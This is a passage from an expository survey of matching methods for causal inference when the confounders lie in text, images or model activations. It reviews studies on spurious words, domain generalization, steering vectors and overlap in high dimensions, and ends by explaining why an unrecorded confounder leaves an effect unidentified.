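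With larger numbers, the formula can rank the wrong word first. Suppose each word has 100 matched pairs and the two labels in a pair are independent of each other.

| Word | Negative with the word | Negative without it | McNemar's statistic | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 90 | 50 | 32 | 11.4 |
| Strongly positive | 10 | 50 | 32 | 26.7 |
| Neutral, used in complaints | 80 | 80 | 0 | 36 |

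The printed formula gives the neutral word the highest score, which is the mistake matching was supposed to prevent. It also scores a positive word higher than an equally strong negative one.

It is unclear from the published rankings which formula the experiments used. On the movie reviews, the top five words after matching were all positive ("great", "excellent", "wonderful", "best" and "love"), as the printed formula would tend to produce. But "told", the top chi-squared word for doctors, dropped out of the top five after matching, which fits McNemar's test better. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (Shan, Foulds and Pan, 2020) extends the method by matching on a compressed version of the text, and gives the same formula. Until somebody reruns the comparison with the standard McNemar's test, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes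 from removing confounding.

### Whether a word can cause a label

The labels in all three corpora come from reviewers' ratings. Reviewers form their opinions before they write, so no word literally affects the label.

Toxicity datasets can be different. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses one in which up to ten people read each comment and judged whether it was toxic, so the words do help to cause the label. Paul's thought experiment from the first section turns the review case into this one by replacing the reviewer with a reader. Shan and colleagues do something similar in their causal graph, which omits the reviewer and draws every arrow into the label from the text.

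Leaving out the reviewer's opinion causes matching to shrink the estimate for "horrible" as well as the one for "said", although only the estimate for "said" should shrink. "Horrible" tends to appear alongside words like "rude" and "awful", so its propensity score is highest in reviews that are already hostile, and matching ends up comparing hostile reviews with one another. The method doesn't distinguish surrounding words that reflect a confounder from those that further express the same opinion.

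Paul concedes that causality fits documents less naturally than it fits patients, but defends the method as a way to find more interpretable and more general features. This defence seems right, because for review data, a high score after matching means that the word is still associated with the label among reviews with similar wording, which is useful to know whether or not the word causes anything.

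### Averaging over a recorded confounder

If somebody has recorded the confounder, a classifier can adjust for it directly. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, set out the back-door classifier from their 2016 paper in more detail. During training, the classifier receives the words plus two extra features that mark the confounder's value, such as one for fast food and one for other restaurants. At prediction time nobody needs to know the restaurant type. The classifier works out the probability of a negative label as if the review were about fast food, does the same as if it were not, and averages the two by how common each type was in training:

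$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z)$$

It may seem surprising that two extra features can matter among thousands of words. The reason lies in a standard result about linear models. Suppose the label depends on a word x and a confounder z through y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z, and that z is related to x through z = δ₀ + δ₁x. If z is missing from the model, the coefficient on the word becomes

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta_1$$

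For "drive-thru", β₁ is zero. Fast-food reviews are 40 percentage points more likely to be negative than other reviews, so β₂ is 0.4. Reviews containing the word are 60 points more likely to be about fast food than reviews without it, so δ₁ is 0.6. The product of β₂ and δ₁ is 0.24, the spurious 24-point gap from the first section. Putting z back into the model subtracts this amount from the word's coefficient.

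A classifier with many overlapping features still puts some weight on words that correlate with the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta reduce this weight by coding the confounder's value as 10 instead of 1, so the model can use the two features that encode it without giving them large weights. They trained a classifier to tell New Yorkers from Angelenos by their tweets, using data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. The weights of the words most tied to gender, such as "bestie" and "makeup", moved close to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank only a little.

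The paper also tested matching by pairing each training example with one that had the same value of the confounder and the opposite label, then training a classifier to tell the two apart. Under the most extreme shifts in the Twitter data, this classifier did no better than ordinary logistic regression and much worse than the adjusted classifier. Another method discarded examples until the confounder and the label were unrelated, and it worked as well as the adjustment on the Twitter data. On movie reviews, with horror films as the confounder, it discarded so many examples that its accuracy fell about ten points behind the other methods.

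Shifts of this kind also occur naturally. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the US Congress from tweets from late 2013, and tested them on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet concerned healthcare. Where its relation to party had changed most, the F1 score of logistic regression fell from .785 to .64, and the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

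The adjustment depends on how well the confounder is recorded. With accurate gender labels, it raised F1 on one version of the Twitter task from .78 to .82, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers corrupted a growing share of the labels. On Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender was even slightly worse than no adjustment when the link between gender and sentiment changed. Men and women wrote similar reviews, and a classifier trained to guess gender from the text reached an F1 of only .64. δ₁ in the formula above was near zero, so there was almost no bias to remove, and the gender features gave the model more to overfit.

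### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

Wang and Culotta address cases where nobody has recorded the confounder. They agree with Paul that matching helps, but object that match quality varies from word to word and that averaging over good and bad matches hides this. They use match quality itself as evidence.

One method works on short texts. For each sentence that contains a given word, it removes the word and uses BERT to represent the five words on either side. It then finds the most similar context in a sentence without that word. In a set of movie reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches "it's rare to see a movie that", and the labels differ. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin", and both labels are positive. The average difference in labels over all pairs estimates the word's effect. If the labels are the same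 in most pairs, as with "spielberg", the word is probably spurious.

The method feeds this estimate into a second classifier, along with measures such as the average similarity of the matches and the word's weight in an ordinary sentiment model. People label 100 to 300 words in each dataset as spurious or genuine, and the second classifier learns to predict those labels. On four datasets of reviews and online comments, its area under the ROC curve was between .66 and .82, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and applied it to another of the same kind, performance rose on two datasets and fell on the other two. For the movie reviews, average match similarity had a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8). So the classifier relies heavily on how easily one word can replace another, which is informative but not a causal effect.

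Wang and Culotta then removed words from the sentiment classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They divided the test sentences by whether the spurious words pointed to the right label. On sentences where these words were misleading, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, the area under the curve rose by up to 20 points for movies and 30 for books. On sentences where they were helpful, it fell by about 20 points. Overall performance gradually declined because the test sets had more sentences where the words were helpful.

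### Matching images across sources

An image classifier has no vocabulary to check word by word, so researchers have built matching into training. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, consider a network that learns from several sources of data, called domains, and must then work on a new one. The domains might be hospitals or camera angles. In their model, each image mixes causal features, which determine the label, with features that depend on the domain. An object is a set of images that share the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from different angles.

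The objective has two parts:

$$\min_{h,\,\Phi}\ \sum_{d} L_d\big(h(\Phi(X)), Y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\substack{\Omega(j,k)=1 \\ d \neq d'}} \text{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j^{(d)}), \Phi(x_k^{(d')})\big)$$

In the network, Φ turns an image into an internal representation, and h turns that representation into a label. The first sum adds up the usual classification error in each domain. Ω(j,k) is 1 if images j and k show the same object, so the second sum penalises the network for representing the same object differently in different domains. Without the first sum, the network could minimise the second by giving every image the same representation.

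Ordinary matching pairs examples that have similar confounders but different treatments. When matching is applied to learned features, the paired examples share what the network should learn and differ in what it should ignore.

Earlier methods had tried to make representations look alike across domains within each class. Mahajan and colleagues show with a small example why this can fail. The label is positive whenever a hidden quantity x_c is at least zero. The network sees two numbers: x₁, which is x_c plus a shift, and x₂, which is the shift itself. The shift is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. The values of x_c also differ between the training domains:

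| | x_c, first domain | x₁, first domain | x_c, second domain | x₁, second domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Negative | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 | −3 to −1 | −1 to 1 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, so a method that requires this would accept it. A classifier that labels an example positive when x₁ is at least 1.5 makes no errors in training. In the test domain, positive examples have x₁ between 0 and 2, and the classifier finds only a quarter of them. The right feature is x₁ − x₂, which recovers x_c, but its distribution within each class differs between the training domains. Comparing pairs of examples with the same x_c would have revealed the shift.

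Often nobody knows which images show the same object. The method called MatchDG then has to find the pairs itself, on the assumption that two images of the same class have more similar causal features than two images of different classes. It starts with random pairs of the same class from different domains and trains a network to bring each pair closer together while pushing other classes away:

$$\ell(x_j, x_k) = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(j,k)/\tau} + \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y_j} e^{\text{sim}(j,i)/\tau}}$$

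Here sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near representations from far ones. Every few rounds of training, the method replaces each image's partner with its nearest neighbour of the same class from another domain. In a second phase, it trains the classifier with the two-part objective, using the pairs it has found.

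Mahajan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and clothing that they rotated by various angles, treating each angle as a domain. Because they made the rotated copies, they knew which images were true pairs. The figures are percentage accuracy on images at 0 and 90 degrees, which the networks had not seen in training.

| Training angles | Ordinary training | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
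|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 15 to 75 degrees | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits, 30 and 45 degrees | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing, 30 and 45 degrees | 26.1 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

Matching worked better when more of the pairs were correct. MatchDG's pairs were correct 29% of the time for digits and 18% for clothing, and its accuracy was between that of matching with random pairs and matching with true pairs.

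A more realistic test was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three collections, training on two and testing on the third. To create a spurious association, the researchers moved every image without pneumonia downwards in the training collections but not in the test collection. With one collection as the test, ordinary training scored about 80% on the training collections and 55.1% on the new one, where MatchDG scored 58.2%. Adding pairs made of an image and an altered copy of it helped more, and this hybrid version reached 64.3%, against 73.8% for a network trained on the test collection itself. On the other two collections, MatchDG was no better than ordinary training, and the hybrid helped on only one.

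### Balanced batches

Another approach keeps the training objective and changes which examples are grouped together in a batch. In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) assume that a label and a hidden variable, such as colour or drawing style, jointly produce each image, and that the link between the two changes from one domain to another. They train a generative model to infer the hidden variable for each image and use it to compute the propensity of each label. They then match each training image with several images from the same domain that have different labels and the closest propensity scores. MatchDG, by contrast, pairs images with the same label from different domains.

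If there are m labels, each image has a partners and the matches are perfect, the chance of a label given the hidden variable becomes

$$\hat{p}(Y \mid Z) = \frac{1}{a+1}\left(\frac{a}{m-1} + \frac{m-a-1}{m-1}\,p(Y \mid Z)\right)$$

Suppose there are ten digits, and 90% of the red images show a 7. With four partners per image, the share of 7s among the red images falls to 19%. With nine partners it falls to 10%, so colour no longer predicts the digit. But adding partners makes the matches poorer, because the method has to use less similar images.

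The method did very well on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but the relation changes at test time. In a version with ten digits, ordinary training scored 14% on the test domain, and balanced batches raised this to 70%. A classifier that ignores colour could score at most 75%, because some of the labels are deliberately wrong.

On DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets, the average gain was 1.6 points over ordinary training and 2.2 points over CORAL, a method that aligns the distribution of features across domains. Without the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, the gains fall to about 0.5 and 0.1 points. On VLCS, a photograph dataset with only five classes, balancing made both methods worse. Wang and colleagues explain that a hidden variable is easier to recover when there are many classes or domains, and that VLCS has too few for its complexity. Matching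 on an inferred variable therefore works best when the confounder is simple and dominant, as colour is in the digits.

### Topic and the search for toxic units

Confounding can also affect interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is doing. One aim is to find the parts of a language model responsible for a harmful behaviour so that developers can switch them off. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) point out that some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others. A part of the model that responds to political prompts might then be mistaken for a cause of toxicity.

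They treat the prompt as the treatment, the activation of one part of the model as a step on the way, and the toxicity of the response as the outcome. Let μ(q, q′) be the expected toxicity for prompt q if that part behaved as it would for prompt q′. The effect that passes through the part is

$$\mu(q, q') - \mu(q, q)$$

They estimate this from ordinary runs of the model, weighting the examples with a version of entropy balancing that makes the topic unrelated to the prompt.

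The experiment used two small models, Bloomz with 1.7 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Both completed prompts from a dataset designed to elicit toxic text, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers sorted the prompts into three clusters, which they treated as topics. They then estimated how much each model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that occur in every layer, contributed to toxicity, with and without adjustment for topic. After adjustment, the contributions were more even, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity appeared to be spread across more of the blocks.

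If this holds up, switching off a handful of blocks would remove less toxicity than the unadjusted analysis implies. But the paper calls its experiments preliminary, and the result is also uncertain because the toxicity rates in the three clusters were similar, at 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, so topic measured this way could explain only a little of the outcome. A model's activations are also fixed by its prompt, so there is almost no overlap, meaning that a given activation hardly ever occurs with a different prompt. The researchers reduced this problem by compressing both the activations and the prompts to 25 dimensions.

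Fotouhi and colleagues' causal graph also has an arrow directly from topic to toxicity, although a language model receives only the prompt. Topic could still have a separate effect if the compressed prompt lost some information about it, or if GPT-4 judged some topics more harshly. Switching off the blocks and measuring whether toxicity falls would be a direct test, which they leave to future work. Researchers can run this kind of experiment inside a network, but not on reviews that people have already written.

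### Topic in steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to make it express a concept such as surprise. The simplest method takes the average activation over examples of the concept and subtracts the average over other examples. This is the unadjusted comparison from the first section, applied to activations instead of labels. If most examples of surprise are about sport, the vector will also partly represent sport.

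In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in what they call a toy experiment. They sorted examples of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, into five topic groups. They then compared a set of examples that kept the natural mix of topics with a set of the same size in which about 90% came from one group. A language model judged the steered text for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, which combine into a score from 0 to 2.

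A vector made by subtracting the average over all concepts scored .565 with the natural mix and .306 with the skewed one, a fall of 46%. Under the skew, the vector pointed mostly along the planted topic direction (cosine similarity .849). When the researchers used the topic labels to remove that direction, the score rose to .583, so the skewed data still contained the concept, but the confounder had obscured it.

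The paper's own method does not use the topic labels. For each concept c it computes a matrix S_c that records how far, and in which directions, the examples' activations lie from the overall average. For the target concept t, with the set N of other concepts, it forms

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N} S_c$$

where r sets how heavily the other concepts count. The method keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading directions of this matrix, where the target concept's examples spread out and those of other concepts do not. On the skewed data the resulting vector scored .543 and was almost unrelated to the topic direction, with a similarity of .071. This needs examples of other concepts that vary in topic, since a nuisance that appears only in the target's examples looks like part of the concept. It is also an easy case, because the researchers had planted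 a single, strong confounder, and the test covered only ten concepts.

Matching is another way to build these vectors. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each activation from the examples of a concept with the most similar activation from the other examples, then takes the difference between the two. This is nearest-neighbour matching with replacement. An activation reflects both the current word and its context, so subtracting a close match should cancel the word and leave the difference in context. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference with a few readable features, then splits the differences into separate directions.

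Hiramatsu and colleagues used medical question-answering text as the concept and general instructions as the comparison. The ordinary difference of averages was a mixture, which the method split into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. They steered a model with each direction and had another model describe the effect. On this dataset, the descriptions for a single direction agreed with one another more than those for the unsplit vector, with average similarities of .33 to .46 compared with .14 to .21. Some of this improvement comes from a later step that filters out unsuitable directions, as they found by applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences.

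Pairing activations has a weakness that matching on text shares. It compares whole activations, which contain the concept as well as other information, so the nearest partner for a medical activation may itself be slightly medical. Subtracting that partner removes part of what the researchers wanted to keep.

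## Why is matching harder when the confounder sits in text or other high-dimensional data?

Many datasets contain a confounder that nobody has recorded as a variable. If the restaurant site lost its column for restaurant type, most people could still tell from a review whether the place sold fast food. Similarly, a doctor's notes may show that a patient is poor even if the record has no income field. To match on such a confounder, an analyst first has to turn the text into a smaller set of variables, which researchers call a representation.

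A representation used for matching must keep enough of the text to include the confounder, or unconfoundedness fails. It must also discard enough that treated and untreated examples still resemble one another, or overlap fails. These requirements conflict. For example, the full text of a review includes the confounder, but overlap fails because hardly any two reviews are identical.

In *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023) show how quickly it becomes impractical to match identical examples. With a vocabulary of only ten words, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible documents. Overlap requires a treated and an untreated example of each, so at least 2,048 documents, and every extra word doubles that minimum. Their study had 1,400 documents.

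### How overlap shrinks as variables are added

Matching on a propensity score removes the need for identical reviews, but it does not restore overlap between the groups being compared. Suppose we want to know whether writing on a phone makes the restaurant site's reviewers harsher, and half of the reviews come from phones. Suppose 100 words each appear in 60% of phone reviews and 40% of the rest, independently of one another within each group. A classifier that uses one of these words identifies the device correctly 60% of the time. With 25 words it is right 85% of the time, and with all 100 it is right 98% of the time. Only about 6% of the reviews then have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, although no single word separates the groups well.

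D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a general version of this. They assume strict overlap, which means that every score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. For two groups of equal size and p independent variables with a variance of 1, their result becomes

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}$$

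where the μ's are the averages of the k-th variable in the treated and untreated groups. If η is 0.1, the average difference can be at most 0.27 with 100 variables and 0.027 with 10,000. In the second case the groups would have to be almost perfectly balanced before anyone matched them.

Dropping the examples with extreme propensity scores is a poor solution because it can discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of examples with scores between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier of treatment, divided by η. If that classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of the examples have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

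The limit is looser when a few underlying factors make the variables strongly correlated. Suppose only the restaurant type affects whether a review comes from a phone, and the probability is 0.8 for fast food and 0.2 for other places. The true propensity score given the whole text is then a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, so it stays between them no matter how many words the analyst includes.

Estimated propensity scores can be extreme even when the true overlap is good. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder with good overlap, and gave the analyst many noisy proxies for it. As the number of proxies grew, more of the estimated scores moved close to 0 or 1. Kallus (2018) warns in *DeepMatch* that deep networks make this worse, because they tend to be overconfident even when they classify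 correctly.

If the 100 words in the phone example have no bearing on the label, the analyst can leave them out, which restores overlap. D'Amour and colleagues favour solutions like this, which change the variables instead of the sample. Leaving out such words also helps because adjusting for something that affects only the treatment can amplify the bias from any remaining confounder. However, it is hard to know which words are safe to drop.

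### Why distances lose their meaning

Matching on the variables themselves has a different problem, because chance differences can hide the confounder. Suppose the site records 1,000 words as present or absent, and each is as likely as not to appear in any review. Two reviews will differ on about 500 words, give or take 16. If only one of those words reveals the restaurant type, reviews of the same type will differ on one fewer word on average, which is small compared with the chance variation. The nearest neighbour is then almost as likely to be of the wrong type as the right one.

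In high dimensions, the bias from matching shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. According to Clivio, Falck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference*, the bias of nearest-neighbour matching shrinks at a rate of about N^(−r/D), where N is the sample size, D is the number of dimensions and r is a constant of at least 1. If r is 1, halving the bias takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in 20.

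On a benchmark of news articles with 3,477 variables, Clivio and colleagues found that matching on all the variables gave an average error of 0.51 in the estimated effect, compared with 0.10 for giving each treated article a random partner. Matching on a propensity score from logistic regression gave an error of 1.46. Images have the same problem. Two X-rays of the same condition may differ in almost every pixel because one patient stood slightly to the left, and Kallus calls pixel distances wholly inappropriate for matching.

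### When the text contains the treatment

Unlike the phone, the word "drive-thru" is part of the review. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) point out in *The Confounder Trap* that a good representation of the full text will therefore include the treatment as well as the confounder. Every review with the word gets a propensity score near 1 and every review without it gets a score near 0, so the two groups cannot be compared. A more capable language model makes this worse because its representation records the word more faithfully.

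To fix this, they mask the words that define the treatment before building the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then differ only in the product, which is the confounder in their example. They prove that if the masked text contains no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders contain, it has at least as much overlap as the confounders do. Paul's propensity score for "drive-thru" already left out the treatment word, since it used only the other words in the review.

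An alternative is to build the representation from the full text and then erase everything in it that predicts the treatment, but this would also erase the confounder, which by definition predicts the treatment. Masking can also fail if the remaining words reveal the treatment. For example, a review that mentions a drive-thru may also complain about the speaker box, which would identify the treatment even after "drive-thru" was masked.

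### Matching on topics

A common way to condense text is a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, built a matching method on topic models to study how Chinese social media users respond when censors remove one of their posts. Censors choose posts for their content, and people who write about sensitive subjects probably differ from other users in what they do next.

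Their method first fits a topic model that allows censored and uncensored posts to use different words for the same topic. It then calculates each post's mix of topics and a score for how typical its words are of censored posts, and pairs posts by coarsened exact matching on both. The researchers usually sort each topic's share of the document into two bins, below and above 10%, and the word score into five or more.

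Matching on a propensity score alone might produce bad matches, such as a post about a protest paired with pornography, because censors are equally likely to remove both. Matching on topics alone might also pair a post about a protest march with one about a holiday parade, because both are large public gatherings.

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the true treatment effect. They took 3,201 real articles on international relations and used a hand-assigned label, whether the article used quantitative methods, as the confounder. They then simulated a treatment that was less common among quantitative articles, and an outcome on which the treatment had an effect of −0.2. This design is called semi-synthetic because the text is real but the treatment and outcome are simulated. They gave the matching method the text but not the label.

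Over 1,000 simulations, the average bias was −0.113 without adjustment and −0.022 with text matching, so matching removed about four-fifths of the bias. Matching on topics alone left a bias of −0.034, and matching on the word score alone left −0.032. The full method kept 393 of the 620 treated articles on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 83% of the time.

Another advantage of matching texts is that people can read the pairs. The censorship study produced a matched sample of 879 posts. In one published pair, both posts quote the same news report about a failed Olympic weightlifter, and one adds a comment. In another, both concern protests in the city of Shifang, but the censored post curses the police while the other repeats an official announcement that a project has been cancelled. These two posts share a topic but differ in tone, which could easily affect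 both the censors' decision and the user's later posts. The study found that censored users were more likely to have later posts removed, but the second pair shows how some confounding could remain after matching.

### Embeddings and hidden layers

Topic models ignore word order, so researchers have also tried matching on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to study a machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Because the subjects of the papers also changed between 2017 and 2018, which could affect the scores, the researchers matched each small cluster of 2017 papers with its ten nearest neighbours from 2018.

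Three of the researchers compared the matches by title without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the embedding matches 70% of the time, the propensity score matches 17% and the random matches 13%. The estimated effect of hiding names on the average review score was −0.17 with embedding matching, −0.26 with propensity scores and −0.25 without adjustment.

The matches that the judges preferred do not necessarily remove more confounding. The propensity model gave about 95% of the papers scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so it barely distinguished the two years. If its scores were accurate, the content captured by the embeddings did little to confound the comparison. Propensity matching would then pair papers on quite different subjects, like the hotels and cafés in the earlier example, without causing bias on average.

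Clivio and colleagues look for something to match on that is smaller than the full data but more detailed than a single score. Rosenbaum and Rubin had shown that a summary of the confounders balances them if and only if the propensity score can be computed from it. In a neural network that predicts treatment, each layer is computed only from the one before. So if the final output is the true propensity score, every layer is a balancing score, and earlier layers retain more detail. Clivio and colleagues matched on the first layer, which had five units.

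On the news benchmark, this reduced the average error to 0.071, compared with 0.100 for random partners. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique that ignores the treatment, did nearly as well, at 0.080. On articles not used in training, the network had almost no advantage, with an error of 0.106 compared with 0.114 for random partners and 0.103 for principal component analysis. Clivio and colleagues concede that the theory requires a correct propensity model, which is rarely available. They also found no link between how well a network predicted treatment on new data and how well matching on its layers worked.

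### Sparse autoencoder features

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tested sparse autoencoders as a way to adjust for confounding in text. Each text activates only a few of an autoencoder's features, which might make matches easier to find, while the full set of features could still cover many possible confounders.

Their pipeline first converts each text into an embedding. An autoencoder with 128 features then represents the embedding using at most 32 of them. A logistic regression with a penalty on the number of features picks out those that predict the treatment. A statistical test on separate data checks whether the remaining features add anything, and if they do, the program includes more of them. Finally, the researchers estimate the effect with coarsened exact matching or double machine learning.

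They simulated treatments with a true effect of exactly 2. In one test the texts were 18,331 posts from online newsgroups, and the confounder was whether a post concerned computers, religion or something else. The probability of treatment was 62%, 73% or 82%, depending on the topic, so overlap on the true confounder was good. In a harder test the texts were 62,007 European Union laws, each with any combination of five subject labels. All five labels affected the outcome, and four also affected the treatment. The table gives the average bias over 100 simulations and the share of treated texts that matching kept.

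| | Three classes: matching | Texts kept | Double machine learning | Five labels: matching | Texts kept | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | .157 | | | .286 | | |
| Topic model | .104 | 2.1% | .080 | .034 | 20.9% | .146 |
| Embeddings | | | .191 | | | .291 |
| Autoencoder, all features | .021 | 0.3% | .054 | .034 | 0.25% | .132 |
| Autoencoder, selected features | .027 | 4.8% | .058 | .031 | 0.42% | .134 |

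In the three-class test, matching on all the autoencoder features removed most of the bias but kept only about 40 of the treated posts. Matching on a selected subset of the features raised the share kept to 4.8% and added little bias. The simulated effect was the same for every text, so discarding nearly all of them did not change the true average effect. In real data the effect would probably vary between texts, and the estimate would apply only to the few that had matches.

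Double machine learning on the raw embeddings did worse than no adjustment. The embeddings did contain the confounder, because the autoencoder computes its features from them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that simple regression models cannot easily extract the topic from dense numbers. Double machine learning also gave very narrow confidence intervals, and none contained the true effect in any test, with any representation.

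With five labels, some combinations had too few treated or untreated laws to compare. Matching drops these laws, while the regression models inside double machine learning have to extrapolate to them. This may be why matching had much lower bias with five labels. But matching on the autoencoder's features discarded more than 99% of the treated texts, and matching on the topic model discarded about 79%.

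A further test, with religion as the only confounder, shows the conflict between the two requirements. Matching on all the features gave a bias of .006 but kept only 0.4% of the treated posts. Matching on the selected features kept 82% but gave a bias of .039, nearly half the unadjusted bias of .087. The selected features always included one for Bible citations and often little else. A post can discuss religion without citing a verse, so this feature misses part of the confounder.

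The autoencoder's advantage over the topic model also depends on where the researchers divide each feature's positive values. The main results use the median. When the researchers moved the cut to the 80th percentile, the topic model's bias in the three-class test fell from .104 to .026, close to the autoencoder's .020. A topic model gives every text at least a little of every topic, so a median cut probably separates texts over differences too small to matter.

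### Confounders that are harder to see

Subjects such as computers and religion are obvious in a text. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) uses a subtler signal. A small version of the language model GPT-2 wrote the texts, and a hidden confounder shifted its choice of words by a controlled amount. The true effect of the treatment was 0.1, but an analyst who ignored the text would get −0.1, an error of 0.20.

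Even when a classifier could recover the confounder from the text 85% of the time, propensity score matching left an error of 0.13 and topic matching left 0.18. When the text held weaker signs of the confounder, topic matching hardly helped. The matching methods used simple models that ignore word order, and a modern language model would probably do better. But the results suggest that success on newsgroup topics is weak evidence that matching will work for a confounder such as a patient's income, which may show only in a doctor's phrasing.

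On the GPT-2 texts, how accurately the propensity model predicted treatment was almost unrelated to the error of the matched estimate. This is expected given the conflict between sufficiency and overlap, since a model can predict treatment more accurately by using words that have nothing to do with the confounder.

### Why the checks can reveal failure but not confirm success

In real data the true effect is unknown, so Zhong and colleagues propose falsification checks, which could show that the pipeline has failed. One check counts the features the selection keeps. If it keeps all of them, the autoencoder is probably too small to represent everything that affects the treatment. With 32 features instead of 128, the selection kept nearly all of them in the three-class and five-label tests, correctly indicating that 32 is too few.

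Keeping only some of the features proves much less. The test compares the selected features only with the autoencoder's remaining features, so it can't detect anything the autoencoder failed to capture. It also stops when it finds no significant improvement, so it may miss a rare confounder in a limited sample.

The other check is to read descriptions of the selected features and ask whether they make sense as confounders. In the three-class test, the most frequently selected features concerned Bible references and computer hardware, as they should. But the pipeline also often selected features for yeast infections, smiley faces and question marks, and still gave good estimates. The yeast feature may help identify posts about neither computers nor religion. An odd feature is therefore weak evidence of failure, and a plausible list may still omit confounders.

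Zhang and Cai propose a more formal test. They predict the treatment from the representation, and the outcome from the representation and the treatment, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If the representation contains the whole confounder and the outcome's random variation is independent of everything else, the errors should be unrelated, so related errors show that something is wrong.

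A model's errors can be unrelated to the device a reviewer uses even when a confounder is missing. Suppose that reviewers' incomes affect both their choice of device and their ratings, and that incomes follow a bell curve with the same spread among phone users and others but a different average. A model that includes the device but not income attributes the whole difference in average ratings to the device. Its errors then have the same distribution in both groups, so the test detects no problem even though the estimate is biased. If income also leaves no trace in what people write, no text feature can capture it, and reading the matched reviews would not reveal the problem either.

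## What does a confounder that nobody recorded do to a matched result?

Suppose the restaurant site has lost both its column for restaurant type and the text of its reviews. Each record now shows only whether the review contained "drive-thru" and whether its label was negative. The 24-point gap between reviews with the word (62% negative) and reviews without it (38%) is still there, but the analyst has nothing to match on.

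### Two worlds with the same data

At least two worlds could have produced these records. In the no-effect world, which the earlier sections assumed, half the reviews are of fast food, restaurant type influences both the word and the label, and the word has no effect on the label. In the real-effect world, all the restaurants are alike, each reviewer uses the word at random with a 50% chance, and using it raises the chance of a negative label from 38% to 62%. The table gives the probability of each kind of record.

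| | No-effect world | Real-effect world |
|---|---|---|
| Word, negative | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.31 | 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 |
| Word, positive | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.19 | 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 |
| No word, negative | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19 | 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 |
| No word, positive | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.31 | 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 |

A method of analysis turns data into an answer, and any given dataset is as likely in one world as in the other, so every method gives each answer equally often in both. If a method reports an effect near zero 95% of the time in the no-effect world, where that is correct, it also does so 95% of the time in the real-effect world, where the correct answer is 24 points. The effect is therefore not identified. A million more reviews would give more precise estimates of the four probabilities, but those probabilities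 are the same in both worlds.

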